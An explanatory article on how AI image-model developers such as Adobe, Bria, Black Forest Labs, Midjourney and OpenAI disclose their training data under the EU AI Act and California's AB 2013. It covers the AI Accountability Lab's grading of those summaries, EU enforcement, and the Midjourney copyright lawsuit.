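Adobe comes closest to disclosing what it used. It says it searched a few photo-hosting, educational and museum sites, rather than crawling the web, for pictures that were in the public domain or whose owners had waived their copyright, but it names only Flickr.com. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review of the first 39 summaries, researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab complained that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, though Adobe is at least a partial exception.

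#### Public datasets

The 3% rule allows readers to work out a little more than the developers wrote. Black Forest Labs says that it trained FLUX.3 on public image datasets, but enters "N/a" where it should list the large ones. If that is correct, none of them supplied more than 3% of its public images. With n datasets, each holding at most 3% of the total,

n × 3% ≥ 100%, so n ≥ 34.

The only dataset the company names is Egocentric-100K, which contains video filmed from the wearer's point of view and would not help someone looking for a photograph. Either the company used at least 34 public image datasets or it should have named one.

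Similar arithmetic suggests that public datasets supplied a minority of Firefly's pictures. OpenImages v7 has about 9 million pictures. If Adobe listed it because it passed the 3% threshold, the public image datasets Adobe used held fewer than 300 million pictures in total (9 million / 0.03), out of Firefly's more than a billion. At least 70% would then have come from licensed collections, other private sources, Flickr searches or AI models.

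OpenAI names Common Crawl but not the snapshot it used. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot every month or two, so a reader can't tell which copies of which pages OpenAI used. In the space for large datasets, Midjourney names none and says only that its data consists of "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online".

#### Licensed and purchased collections

Bria reports an exact figure, 479 million images, although it only had to give a size band, and says it licensed every one. If the photographer never licensed her picture to anyone, it should therefore not be in FIBO's training set. If she sells through a stock agency, she has to ask the agency, because Bria does not name its suppliers.

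Black Forest Labs reports no crawling, but some of its pictures may still have come from the web. The Commission's question covers crawlers that a developer runs or hires. A developer that buys a collection somebody else has scraped can report it as private data, and the Commission doesn't then ask for the websites, or for the seller's name unless it is public. Black Forest Labs says it acquired data from third parties under confidential agreements. Asked how it respected opt-outs, it writes that these third parties "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws".

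Black Forest Labs also says it consults a US government list of notorious piracy markets when deciding whether to exclude data from certain websites. To do this, it must know which websites some of its data came from, so it probably has records it could use to answer part of the photographer's question.

#### Pictures and captions made by AI

The Commission's question about synthetic data would not have covered the Midjourney images used to train Adobe Firefly, because it is limited to data that the developer created or had somebody create on its behalf. Adobe Stock contributors made their AI images themselves and licensed them to Adobe, so Adobe could report them simply as licensed images. Adobe's summary for Firefly Image Model 5 mentions only synthetic images from its own models, so a reader can't tell whether AI-generated stock images were in the training set.

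Bria answers "No" to the question about synthetic data, although AI models wrote all the captions. This answer follows the instructions, and Bria added a note about the captions that the Commission did not require. It also reports up to 120 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of captions for FIBO and up to 19.2 billion for its older model, Bria 3.2. Both models trained on 479 million images, so the captions average up to 250 tokens per image for FIBO and 40 for Bria 3.2. A researcher comparing the two models would know to check the captions before attributing any improvement to new images.

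The same calculation casts doubt on one of Midjourney's answers. Midjourney ticks the boxes for more than 1 billion images and less than 1 billion tokens of text, and describes the text as annotations and captions. That is less than one token per image, far too little to teach a model to follow detailed prompts. Perhaps Midjourney left out most of its captions or counted them as part of the images.

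#### Borrowed parts

Bria volunteers that FIBO contains two parts it did not train, an autoencoder from Alibaba's Wan2.2 and a text encoder from Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. It says their training data lies outside its licensing programme and that it can't vouch for where the data came from. Hugging Face has published a summary for SmolLM3-3B, but Alibaba has not published one for Wan2.2. Because Wan2.2 is an older model, Alibaba has until August 2027 to do so.

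This account is more candid than Bria's marketing phrase "fully licensed" suggests, and it helps customers as well as photographers. The photo agency Getty Images (2026) lists FIBO Lite, a version of the same model, as a dependency of its generator and refers readers to Bria's summary. A business that buys Getty's service can follow the references from Getty to Bria to Hugging Face and see that they stop at Alibaba.

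#### What the photographer could do

| Summary | What she could do after reading it |
|---|---|
| Midjourney V8 | Avoid uploading pictures to Midjourney; block unknown crawlers |
| FLUX.3 | Opt out if she uses the company's models through its API |
| FIBO | Rule out her picture if she never licensed it; otherwise ask her agency, or write to Bria |
| Firefly Image Model 5 | Search OpenImages; check whether she waived her rights to anything on Flickr |
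| GPT-6 Astra | Look for GPTBot in her server's records; block it from now on |

Of these steps, only a letter to Bria might confirm that a model had learned from the picture of the boat. Bria says it records each picture with a link to its origin, and it gives an address for complaints from copyright owners. OpenAI also has a form for copyright complaints on its *EU AI Act* help page, but it does not promise there that it will search its training data for a particular work.

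### The AI Accountability Lab's grades

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* publicly grades how well developers filled in the form. By 2 December 2026 it had found 80 summaries, covering text models as well as image generators. It had graded 64 and was working on the other 16, including the one for ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare. It listed another 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't appear to.

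They give each summary two grades, from A+ to F. For transparency, they consider whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct. For usefulness, they consider whether the people concerned can find and understand the information. They score every section of the form on these points and convert the totals into grades.

| Image model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO | B+ | A+ |
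| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | B | C |
| Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI GPT Images 2.0 | C+ | D+ |
| Meta Muse Image | C | D+ |
| ByteDance Seedream 5.0 Pro | C | D |
| Midjourney's image and video models | D | D+ |

GPT-6 Astra received the same grades as GPT Images 2.0. Of the 64 summaries, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. Several of the best came from small open projects, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's language model Apertus. Bria's high grades show that a commercial company can do well too, though a company that licenses all its pictures has less reason to withhold information about them.

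The detailed scores are worth reading before relying on a grade, because developers earn points for filling in the form. That is reasonable in a test of legal compliance, but it is a weaker measure of how much an outsider learns. AI Accountability Lab's *FLUX.3* (2026) gives Black Forest Labs 100% for its answers on public data, although the company named one video dataset and no image dataset. It also gives the company 100% for transparency about crawling, because "No" can be a complete answer to that part of the form. In AI Accountability Lab's *Adobe Firefly* (2026), Adobe earned only 78% for the same part because it named Flickr but left other fields incomplete.

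The graders did catch vagueness elsewhere, giving Black Forest Labs zero for clarity about user data because the company says customers' material "may have been used". For private data, Adobe scored 17% and Black Forest Labs 62%. The grading pages contain some errors. For example, the notes in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Image* at one point name a Microsoft model instead of Meta's.

The photographer might find OpenAI's summary more useful than the FLUX.3 summary because it names a crawler she can block, although the Lab grades FLUX.3 higher for usefulness than OpenAI's image model. The graders can't compare any answer with the training data, so a high mark for correctness means only that they found no visible errors. A developer could earn that mark while leaving out an embarrassing source.

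The researchers had to do a good deal of work to find the documents. AI Accountability Lab reported in August that it had found some summaries almost by accident, and that OpenAI kept its own on a general help page instead of with each model's documentation. A photographer who doesn't know the phrase "public summary of training content" would have little chance of finding them.

### What enforcement has changed

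Few developers published anything useful in the first months. In late 2025 Open Future found no meaningful summary from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. The preprint of *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) covers the five summaries that an exhaustive search had found by 12 January. In March an AI Office official said that larger companies had hesitated to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

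The number then rose from five in January to 39 in early August and 80 in December. The prospect of fines probably explains much of this increase, although developers also released many new models. A comparison of dates supports that explanation. Developers are supposed to publish the summary before putting a model on the EU market.

| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary |
|---|---|---|
| FIBO | About 29 October 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
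| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| FLUX.3 | 16 July 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

Bria states that FIBO's summary had no earlier version, so one of the best-graded summaries appeared nine months late, on the day enforcement began. Black Forest Labs dated its summary the day before enforcement began. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image and OpenAI's summary for Astra were on time. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026) lists the model's EU release date as "coming soon".

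The 46 models still without a known summary include at least seven image generators: four versions of FLUX.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Imagen 4 Fast, and Bria's FIBO 1.5. In August the researchers could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. By December they had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Alibaba and Baidu are on neither the list of published summaries nor the list of missing ones. The list of missing summaries is preliminary, so this doesn't mean that Alibaba's Qwen-Image and Baidu's ERNIE-Image are exempt.

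#### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The Office has since added separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which the photographer might be able to use to report an answer like ".com, .org, and .net".

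Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some had not published the form or had not answered informal questions, but she did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

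Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's requests for documents as the first of three powers designed to escalate. A company that ignores a request can expect a second, and then a fine for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model, require a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover.

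A fine for an incomplete form would be easier to justify than one for a false answer. Anyone can see that Midjourney has not named its crawler, but to check whether FLUX.3 used no large public dataset, the Office would have to obtain internal records or the data itself.

### California's AB 2013

California's law is broader on paper and vaguer in practice. AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation that covers twelve topics, including:

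- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how many data points they contain, in general ranges, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
- when it collected the data and first used them
- whether it used synthetic data.

The Californian law goes further than the EU form in one respect, because the EU form has no direct question about whether the data includes copyrighted works. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", with no set form and no numerical thresholds such as the 3% rule. It also sets no penalty of its own. xAI is challenging the law in court, and the judges may limit what the state can demand.

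OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short statement that covers the company's systems together, so readers can't tell which data was used for the image generators and which for the chatbots. It describes datasets containing "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content", including data that "may be protected by copyright". The copyright statement would be true of almost any collection taken from the web. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for more information, and the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has four sentences on training data.

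The dates are the most specific part of OpenAI's Californian statement, and they are hard to reconcile with its other disclosures. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives about 2018 as the start of data collection and 2021 as the first use. Yet OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in 2019, so the second date probably refers only to datasets behind the newer systems that the law covers. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that the crawled data dates from approximately March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. It may have counted older pages that someone else had collected. OpenAI doesn't explain these dates in either document, but regulators who compared the two could ask about them.

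### Specification, enforcement and impact

A 2026 paper on disclosure fallacies separates problems of specification, enforcement and impact, a distinction that fits these summaries well. Specification concerns what the law requires developers to disclose, enforcement concerns whether they disclose it, and impact concerns whether anyone can use the information.

| Problem | Examples | Possible remedy |
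|---|---|---|
| Specification | No names of licensors, no captioning models, no small websites, no AI-made pictures licensed from others | Change the form |
| Enforcement | Midjourney's unnamed crawler and missing domain names; no summary for FLUX.2 | Demand answers and fine companies that refuse |
| Impact | A site owner can block GPTBot but can't remove a picture from a finished model | Offer searches, removal or payment |

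Fining Midjourney would not make another company disclose the AI-made stock pictures in its training set, because the Commission never asked about them. A better form would not help much either if developers could leave half of it blank. The Commission intends to revise the template, and the AI Accountability Lab has offered recommendations. At present, a company can avoid listing any websites by buying its pictures from someone else. The easiest improvement would be to require developers to report the origin of purchased collections in the same detail as their own crawling.

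Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that lists of contents will not make companies accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. Researchers do lack this information. They want to know why a developer kept one picture and discarded another, but the Commission explicitly excludes this from the summary when the purpose was to improve the model. The photographer, however, mainly needs to know the contents. Alibaba explained its practices at length in the Qwen-Image report, but she still could not find out whether her website was among the sources.

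The effect on copyright owners is hard to judge so soon after enforcement began, and it depends on what the law lets them do with the information. An owner who learns that a company crawled Flickr can change a licence or take down a picture, but the existing model will not change. Business customers can act more easily, because they can choose another supplier before signing a contract. Bria's summary is probably more useful to Getty's customers than to most photographers, who have no contract with either company.

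### Midjourney's training data in court

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose what its public summary omits. The court hearing Disney and Universal's case has ordered Midjourney to hand over training data. Its order of 29 September 2026 (docket entry 212) deals with copying the data for versions 4 to 8 to the studios' lawyers. For version 8, the public has the summary with ".com, .org, and .net". Versions 4 to 7 came out before August 2025, so EU law does not require Midjourney to provide a summary for them until August 2027.

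If the studios' lawyers had the training data itself, they could look for frames from particular films, count how often each appears, and compare the contents with what Midjourney has told the public. But lawyers who receive confidential material in an American lawsuit can normally use it only for that case, so other copyright owners would learn what the lawyers found only if it appeared in a public filing or at trial.

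Disclosure in court is also slow and limited to what the dispute requires. Four months after Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the parties had to set out their plans for exchanging evidence in a *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), and they have argued about the details since. Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that on 15 June 2026 the court refused to make the studios reveal prompts that had not produced pictures for the complaint. Those failed attempts might have helped Midjourney show how rarely its model copies a character. Tushnet thinks the ruling matters for the fair use argument as well as for the rules of evidence.

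The court has also had to deal with more prompts and pictures from Midjourney's customers than anyone could review in full. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* describes two earlier orders under which the parties use samples, with written rules for showing the other side that the sampling is honest. The Commission's form has no equivalent, so the public has no sample to compare with a developer's description of its own data.

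The photographer could seek similar access only by bringing her own case. If she took the picture in the United States, she would normally have to register it before suing there. She would also have to persuade a judge that Midjourney had probably used the picture before she could see the data that might prove it. The illustrators who sued in 2023 at first managed this only against Stability AI, because they could point to LAION's public dataset.
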